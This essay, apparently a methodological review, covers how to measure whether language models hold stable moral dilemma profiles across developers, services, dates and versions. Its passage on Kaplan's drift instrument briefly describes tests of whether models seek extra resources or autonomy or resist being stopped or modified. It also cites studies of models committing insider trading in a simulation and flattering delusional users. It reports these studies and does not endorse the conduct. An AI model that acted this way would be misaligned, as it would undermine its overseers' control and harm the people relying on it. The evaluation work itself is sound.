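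Kirgis shows the sizes of these differences only in charts, without exact numbers, so the study is better evidence of their direction than of their size. Kirgis calls the results "provocative, but preliminary", mainly because the study has few questions, few answers per question and only one human sample. The study also can't identify which stage of training produced the differences.

Differences in scoring may also distort the comparison. Most models' scores were averages of ten answers, but for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most probable ratings by its probability and added the results. The published formula does not divide by the total probability of those three ratings, so if that total were 90%, the score would be 10% too low. The error is probably small, because three ratings usually cover nearly all the probability, but it affects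 only some developers.

Comparing models from different developers usually means comparing different hosting services too. Kirgis left sampling settings at each provider's defaults, which differ. When a developer hosts its own closed model, outside researchers can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the service. Each of Kirgis's scenes also violates only one moral foundation, so the scenes are not dilemmas. A model that rates disloyalty leniently might still choose loyalty over honesty when the two conflict.

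### Traits that every model shares

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between developers in a test much closer to a dilemma test. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that stood for different values. They tested five models from American companies and five from Chinese ones, recorded how often each model chose each of ten values, and correlated the resulting profiles. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 human participants, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

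Part of this contrast comes from the difference in the amount of data. Each person answered about 110 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 3 points for a value they choose 10% of the time. With 15,000 questions, the standard error is about a quarter of a point. Random error alone would therefore make people's profiles look more varied than they are. Correlation also ignores how strong preferences are, so two models could correlate perfectly even if one's were much stronger. But neither point explains why ten models ranked the values almost identically.

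A trait that all these models share is weak evidence that any one of them has a personality, because psychologists use traits to describe how individuals differ. The trait may still be a real and stable disposition, and it matters to users, who would get similar advice from all ten models. But it could come from things the models have in common, such as similar training data and similar methods of making them helpful. It may also come from the test. The models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the human participants' average, perhaps because some of the actions offered were better advice than others.

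Other studies do find differences. Zhang and colleagues found that preferred values varied by developer in their 300,000 scenarios, but they had selected those scenarios for disagreement between models. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff found that what the models agreed on explained 32.1% of the variation in word ratings, more than any other source. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because a model's deviations on one scale were best predicted by its own deviations on other scales. Huang, Qin and colleagues' own results depended on the instrument. Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out in their questionnaire data, with an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models, but was indistinguishable from them in the scenarios.

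A tester can look for individuality by subtracting the other models' average rate of choosing each value from each model's own rate. If a model chooses honesty 72% of the time and the others average 70%, the difference is only 2 points. The tester does this separately for two halves of the dilemmas, then tries to match each model's profile of differences in one half with its profile in the other. With eight models, guessing would produce one correct match on average. If most of the matches are correct, the profiles are at least partly specific to individual models. If the errors mainly confuse models from the same developer, the profiles distinguish developers better than models.

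### The chat application and the API

Most people use language models through a chat application, while most researchers use an API, which lets their own programs send prompts. The same model can show different profiles in the two because an application has its own system prompt and may add web search, stored memories of earlier conversations and extra filters. It may also choose between several models without telling the user.

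In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models through APIs and to seven through chat applications. The application data came from the personal accounts of 15 people who had used their chosen chatbots for more than six months. Memory, system prompts and settings may have shaped those answers, so any gap between the API and application profiles would have several possible causes.

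The researchers also correlated each person's scores on 40 scales with those of that person's chatbot. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.88, which the researchers interpret as chatbots partly aligning with their users. However, the correlations would be positive without any adaptation if most people and most models scored low on the same scales, such as those for severe symptoms. Comparing each person with other people's chatbots would show how much of the resemblance is specific to a person and their own chatbot.

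A profile measured through an API may not hold for an application, so the tester should test the application too. The tester should use a new account with memory switched off for the main test and treat an account with a long history as a separate condition.

### Recording and checking the service

The procedure has five steps.

1. Name the developer, the snapshot, the provider and the means of access, whether an API, an application or a routing service. On a routing service, select one provider and switch off the automatic fallback to others. Where the provider allows it, also fix the precision, the reasoning setting and the output limit, and turn off web search. Jia found that Kimi K2.6, whose reasoning setting the provider had locked, used up its whole allowance of 16,384 tokens without answering 256 of 258 questions of one type.

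2. Save the complete reply and everything that comes with it, such as the model identifier, the provider's name, the time, the number of tokens and the reason the reply ended. Higton and colleagues recommend publishing the raw responses with the fullest metadata available. Jose's configuration file listed two providers, Targon and Nebius, and nostalgebraist could establish that Targon had answered every request only because the saved files recorded it.

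3. Where the weights are public, run a reference copy on hardware that the tester owns or rents. Record the engine and its version, the precision, the chat template, the system prompt, the type of chip and the number of prompts processed together. Compare the provider's replies to ordinary prompts with this copy at a temperature of zero, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Then give the dilemma test to both at the temperature planned for the study, because a provider could configure the model correctly at zero and differently at other settings. The reference copy is a known configuration, which doesn't make it the correct one, so its precision and template should follow the developer's published instructions.

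4. Give the same dilemmas to at least one more provider, and compare the differences between providers with the differences between models. Suppose a model takes the honest option in 71%, 69% and 61% of dilemmas on three services, while other developers' models average 64%. The services differ by 10 points, but the model's own average of 67% is only 3 points above the others. The tester can't yet call it unusually honest. If the reference copy gives 70%, the service with 61% needs investigating before its answers go into any average.

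5. For a closed model, state that no reference copy was possible. Karvonen and colleagues' method needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on such a model. If two cloud companies offer the same closed model, a tester can compare them, but a disagreement would not show which of them runs it as the developer intended. Even the developer's own service can go wrong. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone undetected for weeks and had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. An entry for a closed model might read "GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API, 3–5 November 2026, empty system prompt, default temperature; weights not public, so not checked against a reference copy".

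## Repeating the test over days, months and versions

On 5 March 2026, Himmelreich put the trolley prompt to GPT-4o 1,000 times, and 30.3% of the answers were yes. Nine days later, the rate was 14% in 100 runs with the same prompt, settings and dated snapshot. Himmelreich was collecting data on wording at the time, and *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* presents the change as an accidental discovery.

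Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two figures, which is more than four times its standard error. The margins of error are about 3 points for the first figure and 7 for the second. The rates were also stable within each session. An earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had recorded 41.5% with the same snapshot and prompt, so the fall in March was the second.

Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which work outside the model's weights. The counts only partly fit this explanation, because the rise in refusals from 13.7% to 21% accounts for 7 of the 16 points. The rest of the fall came from more "no" answers and more replies with no clear answer. Some of the unclear replies open with an apology and then discuss the dilemma at length, so a stricter filter might have produced them too. A new hidden instruction, a different numerical precision or an update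 to the program that runs the model could also explain them.

OpenAI's API sends a system fingerprint with each reply, a code that identifies the configuration that produced it. Himmelreich didn't save this code. A different code on 14 March would have suggested that OpenAI had changed its set-up, but wouldn't have shown what had changed. If the code had been the same on both days, that explanation would have been less likely. Himmelreich did save the model identifier, but it was the same in both sessions, which doesn't rule out any of the explanations.

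### A snapshot, a product name and a successor

Repeating a test can show different things, depending on what stays fixed between occasions. If the tester uses the same snapshot, the weights should be identical, and the test shows whether the model answers alike on different dates. A claim that "this model" has a stable disposition needs this evidence. When the answers change anyway, as GPT-4o's did, the cause is probably the service and not the weights. The change still counts against the profile, because outsiders can reach a closed model only through its service.

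A product name such as ChatGPT, or an API name that ends in "latest", may refer to different weights next month. Repeating the test under that name shows whether users keep getting the same kind of advice. A change in the advice is a problem for anyone who relies on the product, but it doesn't show that any one model is unstable, since the tester may have tested two different models.

A successor is a new model by design. If GPT-5 had kept GPT-4o's profile, this would support a claim about OpenAI's line of models, and perhaps about how OpenAI trains them, but it would not be evidence that either model answers consistently from month to month. A developer can also release a series of models that are each stable but differ from one another.

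### How much a model disagrees with itself in one day

As with repeated runs and rewordings, a steady average can hide reversals. If the model that chose honesty over loyalty in 28 of 40 dilemmas chooses honesty in 28 again six months later, up to 24 of its choices may have reversed, 12 in each direction.

Counting reversals is not enough to show drift either, because some answers would change even if the test were repeated within a minute. If the model has a 70% chance of choosing honesty in every dilemma, two runs will disagree on an average of 42% of them (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 17 of the 40, even without drift.

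The tester therefore has to compare disagreement between dates with disagreement on the same date. Let p be the probability of the honest choice in one dilemma on the first date and q the probability on the second. Two runs on the first date disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two on the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run from each date disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two same-day figures leaves:

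p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Because the shifts are squared, those in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If 10 of the 40 dilemmas go from 50% honest to 90%, another 10 go from 90% to 50% and the rest don't change, the average stays the same. But disagreement between the dates exceeds same-day disagreement by 16 points in the 20 dilemmas that changed, or by 8 points averaged over all 40. The calculation requires at least two runs of every dilemma on each date.

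Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) report same-day reliability figures for moral judgements in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*. They gave six chatbots 90 short scenes, each showing a violation of one moral foundation, and asked them to rate how wrong it was on a five-point scale. Each chatbot rated all the scenes five times, in five random orders. The reliability of a single round, roughly the expected correlation between one round and the next, ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4.

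The paper also gives higher figures, from 0.84 to 0.94, for the average of five rounds. These follow from the single-round reliability, r, by a standard formula, 5r/(1 + 4r), which turns GPT-4's 0.77 into 0.94. The lower figures apply when the test is run only once. Reliability also varied by foundation. GPT-4's was 0.84 on sanctity and 0.40 on authority, and Gemini's was only 0.05 on loyalty.

Oliver and colleagues call this test–retest reliability, but all five rounds took place within five hours. The prompt also told the chatbots that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made their answers more consistent. The results are useful as a baseline. If GPT-4's ratings in January and June correlated at 0.75, that would not be evidence of drift, because ratings from two rounds only hours apart agreed about as well.

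### An instrument for detecting drift

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) builds the same comparison into a test. Thirty of its main questions test self-interest, or whether a model declines options that would expand its own resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs. The other thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six paraphrases. A third set consists of 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, which the model should refuse. A second model sorts the replies into categories, and the score is the percentage of replies in the category that Kaplan counts as aligned. On self-interest, only a clear refusal of the extra resource counts, so a hedged reply lowers the score.

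Every version of a model answers the whole set twice. Because the version is the same both times, any difference between the two samples is noise. Kaplan calls this comparison the null test. Across 40 versions, a typical difference on self-interest was about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan uses the noise to calculate the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. A result must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true drift must be another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of results to be significant. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points. Answers varied more for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, so the smallest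 detectable drift was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, since the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise.

To check whether the test detects real drift, Kaplan induced drift by training both models on medical advice, with varying amounts of it subtly harmful. When all the advice was harmful, Qwen's self-interest score with reasoning on was 12 points lower than after training on correct advice alone. When three quarters was harmful, the difference was about 1 point, too small to detect. With reasoning off, the same three-quarters version scored 30 points lower. A tester who repeats a dilemma test with only one reasoning setting could therefore miss a large change.

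An overall score also hid the change. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, the average fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. That run had few questions, so the later figure of 12 is more reliable.

Kaplan didn't test updates by providers, so it isn't yet known whether the instrument would catch a change like GPT-4o's. The null test may also be too lenient for that purpose. An unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers, and a repeat months later is likely to run on different machines. A tester needs to know how much an unchanged model's scores vary from day to day, as well as between consecutive runs.

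### Thirty days with five chatbots

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured variation between days in ordinary chat applications. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, five configurations scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day in fresh chats. Repeated scores from the same configuration on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two effort settings of Claude Opus 5, and by 0.55 points for Mistral's chatbot.

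Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of this to the order of the 40 actions, which changed every day but was the same for both runs within a day. The same-day baseline was therefore slightly too low. Testers can avoid this by also shuffling the actions between same-day runs.

After that first step, the differences grew slowly for every chatbot except Mistral's, rising by 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap lengthened from one day to 25 days. Judgements from the Claude and Gemini configurations differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points from those the same configurations gave 25 days earlier. Judgements from different developers' chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day, so waiting almost a month changed a judgement less than switching developer. This is the best recent evidence for stability over weeks, although it concerns policies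 rather than moral dilemmas.

The same-day baseline matters for interpreting reversals, in which two answers give the same action opposite signs. Two different configurations did this in 4.3% of same-day comparisons. Gemini did it in almost 4% of comparisons with itself, and the Claude configurations in less than 1%. If Gemini and another chatbot answer once each and disagree, the user can't tell whether the two differ or Gemini's answer happened to vary.

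Vasilyev also found three changes in the services. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new interface. The chatbot's confidence then fell by about a point on a five-point scale, its scores became milder and its comments grew to about three times their earlier length. A plot of the daily scores clearly shows this single step, but averages over pairs of days make it look like gradual drift, because only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spans the switch, while all five pairs that are 25 days apart do.

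The other two changes were temporary. On six days, Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, wrote longer comments and expressed lower expectations of a set of hypothetical reforms. Vasilyev suspects that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Opus 5's answers became markedly more neutral. The share of actions it scored at zero, normally at most 2.5%, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. The share returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The cause is unknown. Vasilyev picked out the five days after seeing the data, but there was also a difference between all the days before the release and all the days after it.

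### When the name stays and the model changes

A model's behavior can change while its product name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. Those models are long out of date, and the task measured ability rather than values.

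Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a reversal in behaviour closer to character. They used 14 scenarios in which a model talks for 20 turns with a simulated user who shows signs of delusion or believes in a conspiracy. GPT-5 graded the replies for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They compared their own results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench. Both sets of tests used the same API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest".

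In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October it showed more good than bad, by a ratio of the same order. OpenAI most likely changed which model the name referred to, or how that model ran. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and two teams ran the tests. But a difference in method would probably have changed the results for the API version of GPT-4o too, and those stayed about level across the same two rounds.

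Longer series, including two that Vasilyev summarises, show smaller changes. Cen and colleagues (2025) queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 American election season and found slow drift and sudden shifts, some of which matched no known update. Nogueira and colleagues (2026) put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. The answers moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and became more hedged over time.

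### Whether a successor inherits the profile

The evidence mostly shows that behaviour changes between a model and its successor. In the chat application, Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much bad behaviour in ChatGPT-4o as in ChatGPT-5, after weighting each instance by its severity. The two models also differed in when they suggested outside help, which matters for a user whose delusion is getting worse, although their similar overall rates made this behaviour look inherited. ChatGPT-4o suggested help most often around the fourth turn and less often as the conversation went on, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it increasingly often until near the end.

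*Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (Naser, 2026) bears most directly on dilemma profiles. In Kaplan's brief description, it traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. *The Moving Target* compares three successive generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks related to trust. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by well beyond what chance alone would produce, and this held when the researchers left out any one benchmark or model line.

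An older study of driving dilemmas, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), measured how far each model's preferences were from people's. The distance stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 for versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and April 2024, but varied more among the small Llama models, going from 1.1 to 0.8 and then to 1.6. A steady distance is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks, because two versions can be equally far from the human average in different directions. For example, one might give more weight than humans do to saving the young, and the other to saving the larger group.

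Successive models can also change in a consistent direction. OpenAI's models, for example, moved towards risk neutrality on one gamble. Such a trend may be evidence about the developer's training, but it means an older model's profile will not describe the next one.

### How stable people are

People don't repeat all their moral judgements either. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants about the same sacrificial dilemmas, the type that includes the trolley problem, in three waves. Some participants judged the same act differently in different waves. Their blog post on the study, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports that retest correlations for sacrificial dilemmas did not stand out from those for other measures of moral judgement, which suggests that the instability isn't only due to these dilemmas being deliberately hard.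 They looked at three possible explanations for the instability and found no evidence for any of them.

Context strongly affects people's moral judgements, which raises doubts about how durable their principles are. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) studied whether differences between people in utilitarian judgement last. They compared the judgements of 122 adults across two survey sessions, and in two further studies they examined consistency across contexts.

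It would be unfair, then, to require that a model never reverse a choice. But a human retest correlation is not directly comparable with the figures from Oliver and colleagues. The human figure usually measures whether people who are more utilitarian than others in one session are still so in the next, while the chatbot figure measures whether a chatbot ranks the scenes in the same order each time. A chatbot could score well just by ranking cruelty as worse than rudeness each time, as almost anyone would. A figure comparable to the human one would require testing many models on two dates and, for each value, correlating their scores across models.

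Memory also makes the comparison between people and models uneven. People may recall their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, while a model in a new conversation can't. If people judge each dilemma only once per session, testers also can't distinguish a change of mind from short-term variation. With models, they can check for that variation by running each dilemma twice on the same day.

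### A schedule of occasions

A workable plan repeats the test at short intervals to catch faults in the service and at long intervals to catch drift. Vasilyev's results are a reason to spread each later round of testing over several days. Someone who tested Opus 5 once a month might have missed the neutral spell in September or mistaken it for the model's normal behaviour.

| Occasion | What to run |
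|---|---|
| First day | Anchor dilemmas twice, in different random orders, and the first fresh set twice |
| Next day and one week later | Anchor dilemmas twice |
| After one, three and six months | Anchor dilemmas twice on each of three days in one week, and a new fresh set twice |
| Release of a new version | Old and new versions on the same days, with the anchor dilemmas and a new fresh set |

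Anchor dilemmas keep exactly the same text throughout, so a change in the answers can't come from a change in the questions. However, a successor model, or a newer model served under the same product name, may have been trained on them, particularly if the tester has published the dilemmas or typed them into an application whose provider trains on conversations. This isn't a concern for a fixed snapshot, because its weights predate the test.

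Fresh dilemmas guard against this, provided they are comparable with one another. The simplest method is to write them all before the first occasion, following the same coverage grid as the anchors, and assign them to sets at random, so that the sets differ only by chance. Each set stays on the tester's own computer until it is used.

When a new version appears, both versions should answer the same fresh set, as the table requires. If they match on the anchors but differ on the fresh set, training on the anchors is a likely explanation, and it is doubtful that the new version inherited the old one's profile. If they differ equally on both sets, the profile has changed. Han and Chua (2026) used a suitable design in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, running a moral reasoning questionnaire ten times each on Claude 4, Claude 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5. Repeated runs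 let a tester compare the gap between versions with the spread within each one.

In every round of testing, the tester should also run an open-weight model on their own hardware, with unchanged weights and software. If that model's profile changes, the fault lies in the tester's own program or scoring. For commercial services, the tester should save the system fingerprint, if there is one, with each reply. Asking the model for its knowledge cutoff takes a few seconds and exposed the change in Sonnet 5, although Opus 5 gave the same cutoff all month.

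Providers also retire snapshots. By the time Himmelreich repeated the trolley study, OpenAI had retired o1-mini, one of the two models in the original, so Himmelreich had to use o3-mini instead. Anyone who wants to compare a model with its successor needs to finish testing the older model before its retirement date.

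## Deciding how many dilemmas, wordings, occasions and runs are needed

Running 40 dilemmas in ten wordings, twice on each of a dozen dates, takes 9,600 calls per model. Few testers will pay for that, so they have to cut something. Extra runs are usually the worst value for money, but many testers keep them because a program can send the same prompt a thousand times, while someone has to write and check every new dilemma or wording.

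### A thousand runs of one wording

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested whether models would commit insider trading in a simulated job. The researchers varied the names, formatting and sentence structure, but not the decision or its trade-offs, and ran each version 300 times. For both DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, the rate of violations differed by about 71 percentage points between versions. With 300 runs, the margin of error for any one version is at most 6 points, so two testers who each used a single version could publish precise rates that contradict each other. A thousand runs of one version would cut the margin to about 3 points but still wouldn't show how much the rate changes with wording.

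Repeated runs also need a different formula for the margin of error, because answers to the same dilemma resemble each other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of answers, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every pair of different answers i and j to the same dilemma, counted in both orders. When answers to the same dilemma tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the clustered error grows. If a model always chooses honesty in the same 28 of 40 dilemmas, the clustered margin of error stays at 14 points however many runs the tester adds. Averaging the runs within each dilemma and treating the 40 averages as the data gives practically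 the same result.

The correction can be large in practice. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller's standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A related formula shows how much N repeated answers are worth if any two of them correlate at ρ:

N(effective) = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.4, ten runs are equivalent to about 2.2 independent answers, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 2.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings by a model were typically equivalent to between one and two independent ones. Weak correlations also matter when the groups are large. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgements, a correlation of 0.066 reduced 8,387 scores to the equivalent of about 870 independent ones. The Python library *evalci*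 (2026) automates the clustered calculation.

A few runs of each dilemma are still worthwhile. Miller calculates that if a model's probability of choosing honesty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 across dilemmas, running each dilemma twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The reduction is much smaller when a model rarely changes its answer. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 scenarios, the typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of runs at a temperature of zero.

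Clustering can't correct for a wording that the tester never varied. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated researchers using one prompt and one judge model to score matches between chatbots. With 2,000 matches, their 95% intervals contained the average over all prompts and judges only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed the intervals around the result for that one prompt and judge.

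### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, handles several sources of error at once. The tester first names the object of measurement, which is what the scores are supposed to tell apart. In a dilemma test, this is usually the models. The tester then lists the conditions that the study samples, here dilemmas, wordings, occasions and runs.

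For each condition, the tester must decide which substitutes would have been acceptable. Kishore (2026) points out in a November tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, that this is a decision about substance. A paraphrase that adds a new criterion is a different instrument, so any change it produces shouldn't count as error.

The theory then divides the spread in the answers into variance components. Five of them matter for comparing models:

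- Between models (M): how much the models' average rates would differ if the test used every acceptable dilemma, wording and occasion.
- Model by dilemma (MD): how much the differences between models change from one dilemma to the next. One model may be the most honest about work and the least honest about family.
- Model by wording (MW): how much those differences change with the wording.
- Model by occasion (MO): how much they change with the date.
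- Runs (R): how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary, together with anything the other components miss.

Estimating them requires a generalizability study, or G-study, in which every model answers the same dilemmas in the same wordings on the same dates. The observed variance between the models' scores includes error, so statistical software estimates the error from the other comparisons and subtracts it.

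A decision study, or D-study, uses the components to predict how well other designs would work, without any new calls. For d dilemmas, w wordings, o occasions and r runs of each combination, the generalizability coefficient is:

G = M / (M + MD/d + MW/w + MO/o + R/(d × w × o × r))

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores on this test and on another test of the same size with new dilemmas, wordings and dates. Increasing r reduces only the last term.

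### Two ways to spend 1,200 calls

The variance components in this example are illustrative and don't come from a study. Each answer scores 1 for honesty and 0 for loyalty, and every call goes to one pinned provider, so differences between providers don't affect the scores. The components are 0.010 between models, 0.060 for model by dilemma, 0.020 for model by wording, 0.005 for model by occasion and 0.120 for runs. A variance of 0.010 between models means that their true rates of choosing honesty have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

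One tester spends 1,200 calls per model on 12 dilemmas, in one wording on one occasion, with 100 runs each:

Error = 0.060/12 + 0.020/1 + 0.005/1 + 0.120/1,200 = 0.0050 + 0.0200 + 0.0050 + 0.0001 = 0.0301

G = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0301) = 0.25

Another tester spreads 1,200 calls per model over 40 dilemmas, ten wordings and three occasions, with one run each:

Error = 0.060/40 + 0.020/10 + 0.005/3 + 0.120/1,200 = 0.0015 + 0.0020 + 0.0017 + 0.0001 = 0.0053

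G = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0053) = 0.65

The error from runs is equally tiny in both designs. With a single run of each dilemma, the first tester would have had a coefficient of 0.20, so the other 1,188 calls added 0.05. The table shows some designs in between, all with 1,200 calls.

| Dilemmas | Wordings | Occasions | Runs of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.28 |
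| 12 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.65 |

If the tester uses only one wording, having ten times as many dilemmas barely raises the coefficient. If there is also only one occasion, the coefficient can't exceed 0.29, however many dilemmas and runs the tester adds.

The tester doesn't have to run every combination. A full test of 100 dilemmas in 20 wordings on six occasions would take 12,000 calls. Instead, each dilemma could appear 12 times, once in each of 12 wordings and twice on each occasion, with all models getting the same combinations. That takes 1,200 calls and gives a coefficient of about 0.80.

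All of this assumes that a wording is a template applied to every dilemma, such as a set of labels or a way of asking the question. If each dilemma instead has its own paraphrases, with unrelated effects, the formula should divide MW by d × w because the wording errors partly cancel across dilemmas. A test with one wording per dilemma is then much less fragile than the first design suggests.

### Estimates from real data

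Kishore's tutorial uses only simulated data, so it can't supply real components. Żatuchin's *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol from September 2026 for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, does have real ones. It reanalysed 250 questions that three models had each answered five times, and measured how well the number of brands named distinguished one combination of model and question from another. The coefficient was 0.96. But for five versions of one question about gifts, which Gemini had answered ten times each, the coefficient at five runs was only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52.

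The answers were about equally noisy in both cases, with a run variance of 0.080 for the 250 questions and 0.082 for the five versions. The difference was in what the scores had to tell apart. The variance between combinations was 0.414 for the 250 questions, but only 0.006 for the five versions. Żatuchin's rule for reaching a coefficient of 0.80 is:

Runs = 4 × run variance / variance between the things compared

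The rule gives one run for the 250 questions and 56 runs for the five versions, though the second figure is close to a guess because there is so little data. An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data, and now recommends a pilot study. The protocol is part of a commercial product from Żatuchin's company. The rule covers only runs, so anyone testing models with dilemmas still needs the full formula.

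Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models suggest uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. For originality, differences between models made up 41% of the variance, prompts 36%, model by prompt 12% and runs 11%. With these shares, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.77 for 100 runs of one prompt and 0.95 for one run of each of the ten prompts, so ten calls with different prompts would rank the models more reliably than 100 calls with the same prompt. Some of the prompts did more than reword the task, for instance by assigning a creative persona, so prompts that differ only in wording would probably matter less. The shares also depend on the score. For the number of ideas, runs made up 34% of the variance and prompts only 4%.

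The effect of wording varies just as much among tests of values. Huang and colleagues found that questionnaire scores typically varied by 9.3% across five prompt variants, while decisions about scenarios varied by 2.5%. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrasing hardly changed the clinical decisions of three frontier models, whereas wording made a difference of 71 points in the insider-trading scenario.

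A single faulty wording can also greatly inflate the error attributed to prompts. Messing gave models a multiple-choice knowledge test in four wordings, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of error due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

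*The One-Word Census* (2026) followed 105 models from July to early October 2026 and found no drift across occasions beyond sampling noise in the group as a whole. But the variance component for occasions is an average over models, so a small one doesn't rule out misleading results for anyone who tested GPT-4o on the trolley problem in the week its answers changed.

A pilot for a dilemma test might use 20 dilemmas, six wordings, two occasions and two runs, which comes to 480 calls per model. Kishore suggests six to ten wordings, because three or four give a very uncertain estimate. If another model classifies free-text answers, the pilot should also vary which model does this. The choice of judge model was the largest source of error on a safety benchmark that Messing analysed.

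### Comparing models and describing one

Some dilemmas draw honest answers from almost every model. If a test contains many of them, all the rates go up but the ranking stays the same, so the coefficient above leaves out differences between dilemmas that all models share. Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions for this reason. If their scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5 across questions, subtracting one from the other question by question halves the variance of the estimated difference, compared with treating the scores as independent.

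The statement that a model takes the honest option 70% of the time has no such protection. It needs the dependability coefficient, usually written Φ, which also counts the variance between dilemmas (D), wordings (W) and occasions (O) as error:

Φ = M / (M + error in G + D/d + W/w + O/o)

Suppose these components are 0.024, 0.005 and 0.003. For the design with 40 dilemmas, Φ is 0.58, compared with a G of 0.65. For the design with 12, Φ is 0.20.

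Margins of error are often easier to use. With 40 dilemmas, the margin is about 17 points for a single model's rate and about 20 points for the difference between two models. With 12 dilemmas and 100 runs of each, the margins are 39 and 48 points. A tester who treated those 1,200 answers as independent would report a margin of 3 points for the single model's rate.

A tester with only one model cannot calculate the coefficient, because it depends on variance between models. The tester can still estimate a margin from the spread of that model's answers across dilemmas, wordings and occasions.

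The numbers needed also depend on the scope of the claim. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If a tester makes a claim only about the 12 dilemmas in the test, the choice of dilemmas is no longer a source of error, but the result doesn't show how the model would respond to any other dilemma.

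### Whether the models are a sample or a list

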